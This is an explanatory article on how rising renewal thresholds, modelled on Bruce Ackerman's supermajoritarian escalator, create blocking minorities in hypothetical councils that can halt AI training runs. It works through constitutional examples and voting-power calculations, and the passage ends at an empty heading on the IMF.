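# Blocking minorities created by rising renewal thresholds in intergovernmental councils

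## Emergency measures that need a larger majority at each renewal

Under a rising threshold, each renewal of a temporary measure needs a larger majority than the one before. Constitutional lawyers devised the rule for national parliaments, so that a government could act fast in an emergency but the state of emergency would still end. In a council of states, the rule means that at each renewal it takes fewer governments to end a measure that most of the others want to keep.

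Suppose that 15 states have set up a council that can halt AI training runs above a certain size. On 1 January, after a serious incident, eight of the 15 vote for a two-month halt, which needs only a simple majority. Renewing the halt requires 60% of the members on 1 March, which is nine states, then 70% on 1 May and 80% at every vote from 1 July. If a vote falls short, the halt lapses and the training runs may resume, whether or not the danger has passed. If no government changes its mind after January, the halt lapses in March because it is one vote short.

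Each vote after January is a renewal vote, without which a time-limited measure lapses. The quota is the number of yes votes (or their total weight, where votes are unequal) that a decision needs to pass. A supermajority is any required majority larger than a simple majority. A blocking minority is a group of members, short of a majority, whose refusal keeps the yes side below the quota. In January no such group exists, because stopping the halt takes eight refusals and eight is a majority. In March seven refusals leave only eight yes votes, too few to pass, so any seven states form a blocking minority. Abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no, since the thresholds count all members and not just those who vote.

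The Council of the European Union, in which ministers of the 27 member states vote on laws, uses the term "blocking minority" officially. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, a blocking minority must include at least four states.

### Ackerman's escalator

The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) made the fullest case for rising thresholds in *The Emergency Constitution*, an essay he wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ackerman expected further attacks, each followed by repressive laws that would outlast the panic. He wanted a legal regime that would let a government take drastic steps for a short time, above all detaining suspects without the usual evidence, and would then end automatically. He called its central device the "supermajoritarian escalator".

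The executive may act alone only until the legislature can consider the matter, which is one week if the legislature is sitting and at most two if it is not. The emergency then expires unless a majority approves it for another two or three months. Extending it for two more months requires a 60% majority, the next two months require 70%, and every later extension requires 80%. If the executive and the legislature use all the time the scheme allows, the first vote at 80% comes about seven and a half months after the emergency began.

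A footnote adds a rule for what happens after a lapse. The threshold for declaring a new emergency starts where the old one stopped and falls on the same timetable. If an emergency ends when the requirement is 80%, a new one declared the following week also needs 80%. Two months later it would need 70%, then 60%, and a simple majority would be enough only after six months. Without a rule like this, a government could let an emergency expire and declare a new one the next day with only a simple majority.

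Some of Ackerman's reasons for the design concern renewal itself. A vote every two months marks the emergency as provisional and forces politicians and the press to ask again whether it is necessary. Under a renewal rule, the measure ends unless its supporters assemble the votes to continue it. The German constitution has the opposite default for its "state of defense", which continues until majorities in both houses vote to end it.

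Ackerman argues that a simple majority should not be enough to keep renewing emergency powers. One reason is that the harm grows with time, since six months in detention disrupts a life far more than a week does. Another is that repeated approval weakens the sense that emergency powers are exceptional. He uses Israel to show where simple-majority renewal can lead. The Knesset can extend an emergency for up to a year at a time, any number of times, and when Ackerman wrote the country had been under an official emergency since its creation. Rising thresholds put the emergency regime "on the path to extinction", because a divided modern society will not produce 80% support indefinitely unless the attacks continue.

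Under Poland's constitution, the president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days and the lower house can extend it once for 60 more, after which it must end regardless of conditions. Ackerman thinks this limit is a mistake because a government that still faces a real emergency will be tempted to break the law. The escalator instead lets the legislature keep renewing the emergency, but only with overwhelming agreement.

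A majority party can campaign on an emergency by telling voters that patriots rally round the government. Escalators, Ackerman writes, give "smaller and smaller minority parties veto power over such manipulations". He intends the veto to grow in this way and expects it to change behavior well before anyone uses it. In his view, a president who knows that the next vote needs opposition support will use the powers more cautiously, so the emergency will be milder as well as shorter. He also hopes that the veto will give some protection to whichever ethnic or religious group the authorities are rounding up, at least where that group is large enough to matter in the legislature.

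The escalator also helps legislators who had doubts from the start. They can vote yes in the first weeks, when the measure would pass without them, and defect later with their credentials intact. Ackerman imagines a vote of 79 to 21 that ends an emergency at the 80% stage. To show that enough potential defectors exist, he cites a scorecard from the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, for the Congress that passed the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001. In the House, 115 of the 435 members had sided with the group on 80% of the issues it scored, and 88 refusals are enough to defeat a measure that needs 80%. The scorecard is only weak evidence of how those members would vote in an actual emergency, when the public is frightened. But it does show that Ackerman had in mind a blocking minority of dozens of individuals, from both wings of politics, who care about civil liberties.

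He saw that needing opposition votes perversely gives a government more reason to hide embarrassing facts from the opposition. His proposal therefore also gives opposition parties the majority of seats on the oversight committees and immediate access to all the documents, so that the people who can end the emergency know what is happening during it. The opposition also supplies the committee chairs, each of whom the governing majority picks from a slate of three.

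### Rising thresholds in national constitutions

Ackerman credited South Africa, which had lived under emergency rule in the apartheid era, with the first escalator in any constitution. It is in section 37 of the South African Government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996). A declaration of emergency lasts no more than 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and no extension may exceed three months. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs at least 60% of them. The Assembly must hold a public debate before each vote.

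Kenya requires a larger majority for the first extension. Under article 58, in the Constitute Project's *Kenya's Constitution of 2010* (2010), an emergency declaration lasts 14 days and each extension lasts at most two months. Two-thirds of all members of the National Assembly must support the first extension, and three-quarters must support any later one. Each vote must follow a public debate.

Ackerman welcomed the South African provision but thought that its two steps were too few for a country with one dominant party. By his figures, the African National Congress (ANC) won 266 of the 400 seats in the 1999 election. The 60% threshold requires 240 votes, so the ANC could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on a party-line vote. It would have fallen 14 votes short of a 70% threshold (280 votes) and 54 short of an 80% threshold (320 votes).

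Ackerman concluded that only a mechanism with more stages can reliably end an emergency. The arithmetic supports the slightly different conclusion that the top threshold must exceed the number of votes the largest party can muster. Kenya's rule also has only two steps, but in a 400-seat assembly the first would require 267 votes, one more than the ANC had.

Even a high threshold does little to restrain a government that can buy or pressure opposition members. In a survey of emergency provisions in African constitutions, Fombad and Abdulrauf (2020) argue that dominant parties and their whips make parliamentary approval of emergencies almost certain, and that governments without a secure majority have bought the votes they lacked. They also point out that a government can avoid the constitutional procedure altogether. Most African governments, including South Africa's, responded to the COVID-19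 pandemic with powers from ordinary statutes.

Trinidad and Tobago has a third version, and its government recently faced the higher threshold. A proclamation of emergency lasts 15 days. The House of Representatives can then extend it by simple majority for up to three months at a time and six months in all, according to a motion before Parliament in March 2026. Extensions beyond six months need three-fifths of all members of both the House and the Senate, Akash Samaroo reported in the *Trinidad and Tobago Guardian* in June 2026.

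Trinidad and Tobago's state of emergency over violent crime took effect on 3 March 2026. The House extended it for three months by 26 votes to 12 (AP, *Trinidad and Tobago extends state of emergency for 3 months over crime*, 2026) and extended it again in June (Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, *SOE extended to September after midnight vote*, 2026). It ended on 17 September, just as the six months of simple-majority extensions ran out. The next day, the government brought a bill to give the security services enhanced powers by ordinary law (Jamaica Observer, *T&T Gov’t defends constitutionality of new crime legislation*, 2026). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the government could not reach the larger majority needed for another extension or preferred not to try.

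The same country shows why Ackerman's footnote about lapses is important. According to Samaroo, the opposition had warned that a constitutional loophole could keep emergency powers going for years, and the prime minister scoffed at this. Fresh proclamations are one obvious way to do it. An earlier emergency, which began in July 2025, had gone through the House under the same simple-majority clause, and the new proclamation of March 2026 needed only a simple majority again. By then, AP reported, the country had spent roughly ten of the previous 14 months under an emergency. Under Ackerman's rule, the second emergency would have started at the threshold the first had reached, less a reduction for the time in between.

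| | Before any extension | First extension | Later extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman's proposal | executive alone, one to two weeks | simple majority, two or three months | 60%, then 70%, then 80% thereafter, two months each |
| South Africa | 21 days | majority of all members, up to three months | 60% of all members, up to three months each |
| Kenya | 14 days | two-thirds of all members, up to two months | three-quarters of all members, up to two months each |
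| Trinidad and Tobago | 15 days | simple majority of the House, up to three months | simple majority of the House up to six months in total, then three-fifths of all members of both houses |

### When the voters are states

All of these rules are meant for a legislature, usually one with hundreds of members. A council of states differs from a legislature in ways that directly affect who ends up with the veto.

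The most obvious difference between a council and a parliament is size. In a 400-seat assembly, raising the threshold by ten percentage points requires 40 more votes, and it takes 81 members to block a renewal at 80%. In a council of 15, the same increase requires one or two more states, and four can block at 80%. Four governments can quickly agree on a common position, but they may also have nothing in common except a reason to want this particular measure ended. An election in one country may decide whether a renewal passes, which a by-election for one parliamentary seat rarely does.

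Delegates to a council also vote as their governments instruct. Ackerman relies on individual legislators who grow uneasy, listen to the debate and eventually break with their side. A delegate who finds the debate persuasive still has to vote as instructed. Ackerman concedes that European parliaments already work partly this way, since party leaders rather than individual deputies make the crucial decision. A government, like his doubting legislators, can support a halt twice and refuse the third time. But it will do so because its calculation of national interest has changed, and it can trade its vote for something unrelated.

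Legislators are formally equal, and each represents a broadly comparable number of people, but states differ widely in population. In the figures that the Council of the EU (2025) adopted for its own votes, Germany has 18.47% of the Union's people and Czechia 2.42%. For a halt on AI training, the most important inequality is that a few states ("frontier-AI states") host developers able to train the most capable AI models, while most states host none. If every state has one vote, a frontier-AI state has no more say than a neighbor whose companies the halt does not affect. If votes are weighted by population or economic size, one large state may be able to defeat a renewal alone.

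Probably the deepest difference is who the emergency measures restrict. In Ackerman's setting, the minority party that holds the veto is a rival of the government and has its own reasons to be suspicious, but it is usually not the target of the emergency powers, and its leaders are not the ones in detention. In the council, the frontier-AI states are voting on a restriction of their own industries. Ackerman might not object to that in principle, since he wanted groups who bear the burden of an emergency to have some influence over it. But it makes their refusals harder to interpret. When an opposition party that voted yes in the first month votes no in the sixth, this is some evidence that the emergency has eased. A frontier-AI state has a commercial and strategic motive to refuse from the first day, whatever happens to the danger, and that motive may well get stronger as the halt continues.

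A halt on AI training may also differ from Ackerman's case in who holds the information. His oversight committees exist because the executive knows things that the minority does not. With a training halt, the potential blockers may know most, because the developers and data centers are on their territory, and the states in favor of the halt may have to ask them for information.

Ackerman most feared that a ruling party would prolong an emergency to win an election, an abuse with no close counterpart in a council. The nearest is a majority of states without advanced AI industries prolonging a halt to hold back the few states that have them. This could realistically happen, and a frontier-AI state would have good reason to want protection against it before joining. How much protection a rising threshold gives, and to whom, depends on the number of members and the distribution of votes.

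Two invented councils illustrate this. The 15-member council that voted in January gives each state one vote. Adopting a measure takes more than 50% of all members, and successive renewals take 60%, 70% and 80%. The five-member council uses the same thresholds but is a weighted council, meaning that some members have more votes than others. State A has 40 votes, B has 25, C has 15, and D and E have 10 each, for a total of 100. With 65 votes between them, A and B can impose a halt and renew it at 60% even if the other three object, but at 70% they need at least one of them.

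## How many states can block a renewal, and how to measure their power

If each of a council's n members has one vote and a decision needs q yes votes, it can still pass when n − q members refuse to vote yes, but not when one more refuses. The smallest group that can block it therefore has n − q + 1 members. In the 15-member council, the quota rises from eight votes in January to nine in March, 11 in May and 12 from July onward, so the smallest blocking group shrinks from eight members to seven, five and then four.

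The quota for renewal rises by half between January and July, which halves the number of states needed to block it. A government that wants the halt to end needs six partners to block renewal in March but only three in July.

Two existing bodies suggest how large a real council might be. The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safeguards, has 35 members, according to the IAEA (2025). The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 41. Neither renews measures under a rising threshold, but applying the same four thresholds to councils of those sizes would give the following quotas and blocking numbers.

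| Members | More than 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 to pass, 8 to block | 9 to pass, 7 to block | 11 to pass, 5 to block | 12 to pass, 4 to block |
| 35 | 18 to pass, 18 to block | 21 to pass, 15 to block | 25 to pass, 11 to block | 28 to pass, 8 to block |
| 41 | 21 to pass, 21 to block | 25 to pass, 17 to block | 29 to pass, 13 to block | 33 to pass, 9 to block |

At the 80% stage, the blockers make up 27% of the smallest council and 22% of the largest. These shares are similar, but more governments have to agree with each other to block a renewal in a larger council. The IAEA Board, for example, has grown from 23 members to 35 (Mayhew, 2026, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*). At an 80% threshold, that growth would raise the number of states needed to block a renewal from five to eight.

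### Rounding, absence and abstention

Seventy percent of 15 is 10.5, so the quota rounds up to 11 votes, making the effective threshold 73%. This rounding is why the number of states needed to block a renewal drops by two between March and May but by only one at the other steps. In the 35-member council, the quota rises by three votes, then four, then three. With 41 members, each step happens to add four.

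In small councils, rounding can cancel a threshold increase. If ten states have one vote each, "more than 50%" and "60%" both mean six votes, so the first renewal needs no more votes than the adoption. With five equal votes, the quotas are three, three, four and four, so only one of the three planned increases takes effect.

Rounding also makes the blocking number change in steps as members join or leave. At an 80% threshold, a renewal can pass even if one-fifth of the members refuse, so blocking it takes one-fifth of the membership, rounded down, plus one. That is three states in a council of 14, four in a council of 15 to 19, and five in a council of 20. If one state left the 15-member council, the July quota would still be 12 (80% of 14 is 11.2), and three of the remaining states could end the halt. A hostile state would therefore hurt the July renewal as much by withdrawing as by staying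 and voting no.

The number of states needed to block a renewal also depends on the threshold's exact wording. If the 15-member council's rule required "more than 80%" instead of "at least 80%", the July quota would be 13 and three refusals would block renewal.

A drafter must also decide which members the percentage is based on. Suppose 11 states vote yes in July, none vote no, and four delegates are absent. Because the 15-member council counts all members, the halt lapses. If the rule required 80% of the members "present and voting", the same votes would renew the halt.

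Under "present and voting", abstentions can lower both the number of no votes needed to block a renewal and the number of yes votes needed to pass it. If five states abstain, the council casts ten votes, and an 80% threshold requires eight of them to be yes. Three no votes then defeat the renewal, one fewer than when every state votes. But the eight yes votes that would pass it are only a bare majority of the membership, and no more than the halt needed in January.

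Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, point out that EU institutions treat abstention in three different ways. In the Council, it counts as a no under qualified majority voting and as a yes under unanimity. In the European Parliament, it is a separate third option.

If the threshold counts all members, a government that wants the halt to end can stay away instead of opposing it openly. Under a "present and voting" rule, somebody has to vote against the halt on the record. That seems an advantage if the worry is that frontier-AI states will pressure smaller ones, but the rule then needs a quorum (a minimum attendance) so that a handful of states cannot keep the halt going.

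### Measures of voting power

A government can use the blocking number to see how many allies it needs, but not how much its own vote matters. Voting theorists have devised several measures of that. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, trace the oldest to Lionel Penrose, an English psychiatrist and mathematician who in 1946 was considering how to share out votes in the UN General Assembly. Few people noticed his paper, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf independently worked out much the same measure in 1965.

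The method starts by listing every way the members could split into a yes side and a no side. With 15 members, there are 2^15, or 32,768, possible splits. The yes side wins if it reaches the quota. A member of a winning yes side is critical if that side would fall below the quota without it.

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure of a state's power is the share of all possible yes-no splits among the other members in which that state's vote decides the result. In a council of 15, the other 14 states can split in 16,384 ways. With a quota of eight, a state's vote decides the result when exactly seven of the others vote yes, which happens in 3,432 splits, or 21%. With a quota of 12, exactly 11 of the others must vote yes, which happens in 364 splits, or about 2%.

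On this measure every state loses power as the threshold rises, which seems odd, because each of them finds it easier to wreck a renewal. The sociologist James Coleman offered a way to separate the two effects. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, sets out his three measures:

- The *power to act* belongs to the council as a whole. It is the share of all possible splits in which the decision passes.
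- A member's *power to prevent* is the share of winning splits in which that member is critical. In other words, of all the cases in which the measure would pass, it is the share in which this one state could defeat it by changing sides.
- A member's *power to initiate* is the share of losing splits that the member could turn into winning ones by changing from no to yes.

In the July vote, only 576 of the 32,768 possible splits reach the quota of 12, so the power to act is 1.8%. Each state is critical in 364 of those 576, which gives it a power to prevent of 0.63. A state could turn 364 of the other 32,192 splits into a pass by switching its vote to yes, so its power to initiate is 0.01.

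| Vote | Quota | Council's power to act | Penrose-Banzhaf measure | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| March | 9 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| May | 11 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| July | 12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

A state's power to prevent a renewal is three times as high in July as in January because winning majorities have fewer votes to spare. In January, 39% of the possible vote splits that pass a renewal have exactly eight yes votes, the minimum required. In July, 79% have exactly 12, the new minimum. Every member of a minimum majority is critical, meaning the renewal would fail if that member switched to no.

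At an 80% quota, each state's power to prevent stays near 0.6 however many members the council has, so a larger membership gives little protection against blocking. In a council of 35, this power rises from 0.14 at a simple majority to 0.62 at 80%, almost the same as the 80% figure for the council of 15.

In an ordinary vote, Coleman's "power to prevent" protects the status quo. In a renewal vote, the halt is already in force, so the "power to prevent" is the power to end it, and the "power to initiate" is the power to keep it from lapsing. By July, a state that wants the halt to continue has lost about 95% of the power to initiate that it had in January.

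Governments choosing a voting rule tend to consider only what it would let them block. Leech gives an example from the 1943 talks between Britain and the United States on what became the International Monetary Fund. The Americans, with about a third of the votes, wanted major decisions to require four-fifths so that they could block any they disliked. John Maynard Keynes, for the British, replied that the rule would limit the Americans' power to make changes as much as it would help them stop unwelcome ones. A frontier-AI state that insists on an 80% threshold runs the same risk. It may later want to extend a halt, perhaps because a rival's training run alarms it, and four other states could block the extension.

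Leech and Machover (2002), in *Qualified Majority Voting*, explain what the Penrose-Banzhaf measure means with a thought experiment about buying a vote. An outsider will gain a million euros if a council passes a resolution and lose a million if it does not. The outsider knows the voting rule but nothing about the members. If a member offers to sell its vote, the outsider should pay at most that member's Penrose-Banzhaf measure times a million euros. In the 15-member council, that is about €209,000 in January and €22,000 in July.

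A buyer who wants the resolution to fail would pay the same price as one who wants it to pass. The price drops by July because the resolution then needs 12 of 15 votes, and if states voted by tossing coins, it would nearly always fail without anyone buying a vote. The power to prevent is calculated only from renewals that would otherwise pass, so it is the more useful number for a state that fears a long halt or for states trying to keep one going.

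Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a rival measure in 1954. It assumes that members join the yes side one at a time in random order, and a member's Shapley-Shubik index is the chance that its vote brings the total up to the quota. Where all votes are equal, each of the 15 states is as likely to join eighth as 12th, so its index stays at one-fifteenth however high the quota rises. The same is true of the Penrose-Banzhaf measure if the members' scores are rescaled to add up to one. Leech thinks the habit of rescaling is one reason researchers have made so little use of Coleman's measures.

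Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Penrose-Banzhaf and Coleman measures capture a voter's influence, meaning its ability to change the result, while the Shapley-Shubik index measures a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves, such as posts in a coalition government. A halt on AI training binds every state whichever way it voted and gives the winners nothing to divide. Influence is therefore the more relevant concept here, at least until governments start trading their votes for something else.

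### How the quota changes power in a larger council

Leech and Machover made the most systematic study of the effects of changing the quota. They took the 27-member EU Council envisaged by the Treaty of Nice and raised the quota from 51% to 99% of the total weight in steps of one percentage point. To isolate the effect of the quota, they recalculated the voting weights at each step so that members' relative power stayed proportional to the square root of their populations.

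The council's power to act fell from 0.47 at a quota of 51% to 0.20 at 60%, 0.05 at 70% and 0.015 at 80%. Every member's power to prevent rose steadily up to a quota of about 75%. These changes are similar in direction and rough size to those in the 15-member council, but the power to act starts falling at a lower quota because coin-toss votes cluster closer to an even split when there are more voters.

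They also calculated how often the council would go against the people it represents. When more citizens oppose an outcome than support it, the difference is the "majority deficit". The average deficit rose from fewer than 1,800 people at a quota of 51% to about 8,100 at 77%. These numbers are tiny compared with the EU's population because the model treats citizens' opinions as coin tosses too. The more than fourfold increase is still informative, because a high quota lets a minority of governments prevail, and those governments may represent a minority of the people.

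Leech and Machover found that almost nothing changed above about 76%, but this plateau comes from recalculating the weights. To keep relative power constant at such high quotas, Germany's weight had to climb toward the whole of the total. When they held the weights fixed at the levels in the treaty, the power to act kept falling toward its value under unanimity, about one in 134 million. The plateau therefore does not show that raising a threshold from 80% to 90% is harmless. There is no plateau with equal votes either. If the 15-member council went on to require 13, 14 and then 15 votes, each state's power to prevent would rise from 0.63 to 0.75, 0.88 and finally 1, when every member has a veto.

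### The chance that a halt survives four votes

A coin toss is a poor model of each state's vote when most members want the halt. Suppose each of the 15 states supports the halt at each vote with a probability of 80%, independently of the other states and of its own earlier votes. The probability of exactly k yes votes is then C(15, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(15 − k), where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k states out of 15. The probability that a vote succeeds is the sum of these probabilities for k from the quota to 15.

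| Vote | Quota | Chance that this vote passes | Chance that the halt is still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| March | 9 | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| May | 11 | 83.6% | 81.7% |
| July | 12 | 64.8% | 53.0% |

On average, 12 of the 15 states support the halt at each vote, but it has only a 53% chance of passing all four votes. If each vote required a simple majority, the chance would be 98%. Two more votes at the 80% threshold follow in September and November. The halt has a 22% chance of surviving all six, compared with 97% under a simple majority.

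The result depends heavily on how likely each state is to support renewal. If each state has a 90% chance of voting to renew, the halt survives the first four votes 93% of the time. At 70%, it survives them only 13% of the time. The size of the council makes little difference, because a larger council is more likely to pass the vote that requires 70% but less likely to pass the one that requires 80%. With 35 members and an 80% chance of support from each, the halt survives 55% of the time.

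These figures assume independence, which fails in several ways. One is that governments rarely make a new decision every two months. At the opposite extreme, each state decides in January, with the same 80% chance of favoring the halt, and never changes its mind. The halt then survives all four votes if at least 12 states favor it, because a group large enough for July is large enough for the earlier votes. The chance of that is 65%, and it is still 65% in November, because repeated votes at the same threshold endanger a halt only if governments change their minds between them.

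Support may also fall as the costs mount and the memory of the incident fades. Suppose each state's probability of voting yes is 90% in January, 85% in March, 80% in May and 75% in July. Average support is slightly higher than in the original calculation, but the chance of surviving all four votes falls to 38% because support is weakest when the threshold is highest. Ackerman wanted emergency powers to lapse this way once their justification had gone. This is a problem for a halt on AI training if support fades faster than the danger.

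The states are also not interchangeable. If 12 governments are certain to vote yes and three are certain to vote no, average support is again 80%, but the July vote is certain to pass. The three firm refusals make each of the other 12 members a veto state, because the vote will fail if any one of them changes its mind. This is probably more realistic than assuming 15 identical states, since frontier-AI states on the council have a standing motive to refuse.

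The calculation also leaves out bargaining. Governments count the votes beforehand, and a reluctant supporter that learns its refusal would end the halt may vote to renew for fear of the blame, or may ask for something in return. States also influence each other, so their votes tend to move together.

Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*, regard EU governments as similar rather than independent, since support from some makes support from others more likely. They draw on a 1977 result by Philip Straffin about the chance that a voter decides the outcome. This chance equals the Penrose-Banzhaf measure if each voter's probability of voting yes is drawn separately and at random, and the Shapley-Shubik index if all voters share one randomly drawn probability.

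The choice greatly affects the council's power to act. Under the shared probability, every number of yes votes from zero to 15 is equally likely, and four of those 16 totals reach a quota of 12. A July renewal would then pass 25% of the time, compared with 1.8% under independent coin tosses.

### Do power measures tell us anything if they ignore preferences?

In *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism* (1996), the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis reject this whole way of measuring power, at least for the EU. Their example is a council of seven equal members in which five votes carry a decision. There are 21 ways to pick five members out of seven, and a standard index treats all 21 combinations alike, giving each member one-seventh of the power.

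The seven governments can be placed on a line from 1, which wants the least European integration, to 7, which wants the most. A group made up of only 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 never forms, because any proposal that both 4 and 6 prefer to the status quo also appeals to 5, which stands between them. The only possible groups of exactly five are therefore 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Members 3, 4 and 5 belong to all three groups, while 1 and 7 belong to one each, so by this count each of the three central members has three times as much power as a member at either end. Garrett and Tsebelis conclude that the usual indices overrate governments with extreme views and underrate those in the center.

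Felsenthal and Machover reply that if only neighbors on the line can vote together, this should hold for no votes as well as yes votes. But if 2 through 6 vote yes, then 1 and 7 vote no together, even though they are at opposite extremes. A consistent version cuts the line at one point, with everyone on one side voting yes and everyone on the other voting no.

That version fits a renewal vote well. If the 15 states are ranked from the most supportive of the halt to the most opposed, and vote according to that ranking, the eighth state decides the outcome in January, the ninth in March, the 11th in May and the 12th in July. Each increase in the threshold makes a more reluctant government decisive. Coleman's measures show that the power to prevent grows, but they give all 15 states the same score, so they don't show which states will be able to use it.

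Garrett and Tsebelis also object, in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999), that the indices leave out the power to set the agenda, which belongs to whoever writes a proposal that others find hard to amend. If whoever drafts a renewal in the 15-member council can change its terms, they can exempt some kinds of training or shorten the halt until the 12th state is willing to vote yes. A rising threshold might then weaken the halt step by step instead of ending it. Felsenthal and Machover answer that one can model several bodies acting in sequence, and that the distribution of power inside a single body is worth knowing anyway. The second point seems right, but it does not reduce the drafter's advantage.

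The main defense of the indices is that people have to choose a constitution before they know how its members will vote. Felsenthal and Machover borrow John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" to make this argument. Alliances and policies change when governments do, so it would be wrong to fit a permanent rule to the preferences of the day. Britain and Spain may be far apart on fishing and close together on the next issue. Felsenthal and Machover think anyone studying actual power should start with the power that the rule alone confers, then add information about preferences. Leech and Machover use their example of a vote buyer to make a related point against those who think the probability that a vote will matter is meaningless. The buyer must accept or refuse the price, and either choice implies a judgment about that probability.

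In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis objected that defenders of power indices model uncertainty as if outcomes were spread evenly over all possible states of the world. In their 1996 article, they had already denied that EU governments' preferences are random from one issue to the next.

Some evidence suggests that the indices do better in practice than this criticism implies. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) reports that Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén compared the standard indices in 2011 with a measure that allows for strategic behavior. The results were quite similar, assuming that the European Commission's aims come from the same distribution as the governments' own. Petróczy and Csató cite an estimate that voting power explains as much as 90% of how the EU's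 budget is divided among its members, though they add that the true share may be lower. However, the winners of a budget vote can divide the money among themselves, so this evidence has limited bearing on a vote about whether to halt.

The indices are most likely to mislead when they measure the power to act. A power to act of 0.02 in July does not mean that a renewal has a 2% chance of passing. By Petróczy and Csató's count, only 13.2% of the possible groups of EU states now amount to a qualified majority, yet the Council routinely passes laws because governments usually negotiate a text until enough of them can accept it.

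The objection about preferences is stronger for a council that votes on halting AI training than for the EU Council, which votes on everything from fisheries to banking and whose members line up differently each time. The 15-member council votes on nearly the same question every two months, so its members will probably line up in roughly the same order, and everybody will know which of them host the leading developers. Governments know less when they draft the treaty, perhaps years earlier, because they cannot be sure which states will be frontier-AI states by the time it is used. It therefore makes sense at the drafting stage to compare thresholds by the power they would give to any member.

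Coleman (1968) wrote in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* that his measures of the power conferred by rules are a useful input to predictions of behavior, but not a basis for them. Once the halt is in force, a government trying to maintain it would learn more from ranking the other members by their willingness to continue, and finding out what the 12th one wants, than from these measures.

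## Weighted votes and double majorities

When votes carry different weights, opponents can block a renewal if their combined weight, rather than their number, exceeds the total minus the quota. The five-member council has 100 votes, so with a quota of 60, opponents need 41, whether those votes belong to one state or to four.

Suppose the council has five members: A (40 votes), B (25), C (15), D (10) and E (10). They adopt a halt in January and vote on renewing it on the same dates as the 15-member council.

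| Vote | Quota | Votes needed to block | Smallest groups that can block | Winning groups, out of 32 | Chance of passing if each state is 80% likely to vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 51 | 50 | A with any other state; B and C with D or E | 14 | 87.0% |
| March | 60 | 41 | A with any other state; B with any two of C, D and E | 13 | 86.5% |
| May | 70 | 31 | A alone; B with C, D or E; C, D and E together | 8 | 71.7% |
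| July | 80 | 21 | A alone; B alone; C with D or E | 5 | 59.4% |

No state can block renewal alone in January or March. A is one vote short of a veto in March, because the other four states have exactly the 60 votes needed to renew the halt. In May those four are ten votes short, so A can end the halt alone. In July B can too, because the four states other than B have only 75 votes.

The 15-member council, by contrast, still needs five refusals to end its halt in May. Small drafting choices also matter more when one member is this large. A's veto would begin two months earlier if the March rule required "more than 60%" instead of "at least 60%", or if A had 41 votes and B had 24.

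If each state independently has an 80% chance of voting yes in each vote, the halt survives all four votes 32% of the time, compared with 53% in the 15-member council. Part of this difference comes from having so few members and from one state holding 40% of the votes. Under these conditions, even a simple-majority vote fails 13% of the time, and the halt would survive four of them in a row only 57% of the time. Raising the thresholds lowers that to 32%. About 41 of every 100 July votes fail, and A, B or both refuse in 36 of those 41.

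The halt's chance of survival also depends on which state is wavering. If A's probability of voting yes drops to 50% while the others stay at 80%, the halt survives only 8% of the time, compared with 26% if E drops to 50% instead. If A is certain to vote yes, the halt survives 64% of the time. A government that wants to keep this halt in force should therefore focus mainly on A, and also on B from July.

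### How A's share of power falls as it gains a veto

A's share of the five members' combined Penrose-Banzhaf scores falls at every step, from 50% in January to 33% in July, even though A gains a veto in that period.

| Quota | A's share of power | B's share | E's share | A's power to prevent | B's power to prevent | E's power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 17% | 8% | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
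| 60 | 44% | 20% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 70 | 40% | 30% | 10% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 33% | 33% | 7% | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both measures start from the number of winning groups in which a member is critical. One divides it by the total for all members, and the other, the power to prevent, divides it by the number of winning groups. In January A is critical in 12 of the 14 winning groups, and the other four members are critical 12 times between them, so A has half of the total of 24. In July only five groups can win. A and B are critical in all five, C in three, and D and E in one each, so A has five out of a total of 15, or a third. Its power to prevent rises from 12 out of 14 to five out of five.

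A's share falls because other members gain vetoes, not because A's own veto weakens. Under unanimity all five states have the same share, and E can end the halt as surely as A can. The share is useful for comparing members, but it is misleading when the question is whether one state can end a measure. The relevant figure for that is the state's power to prevent.

If A wants the halt to continue, though, it has lost out, because its power to initiate falls from 0.67 in January to 0.19 in July. Keynes warned the Americans of this kind of loss in 1943.

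Comparing each state's share of power with its share of the votes could also give negotiators false reassurance. At a quota of 70, A has 40% of the votes and exactly 40% of the power, so the rule is fair to A by that test. But this is also the first threshold at which A can end the halt alone.

Weights can also be a poor guide to the smaller members' power. C has 15 votes and E has 10, but they have identical power at quotas of 60 and 70 because C's extra five votes never determine whether a group reaches the quota. In January C is as powerful as B, which has 25 votes. In July C has three times as much power as E, since C can block a renewal with just one small partner, whereas D and E together have only 20 votes and cannot.

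### The International Monetary Fund

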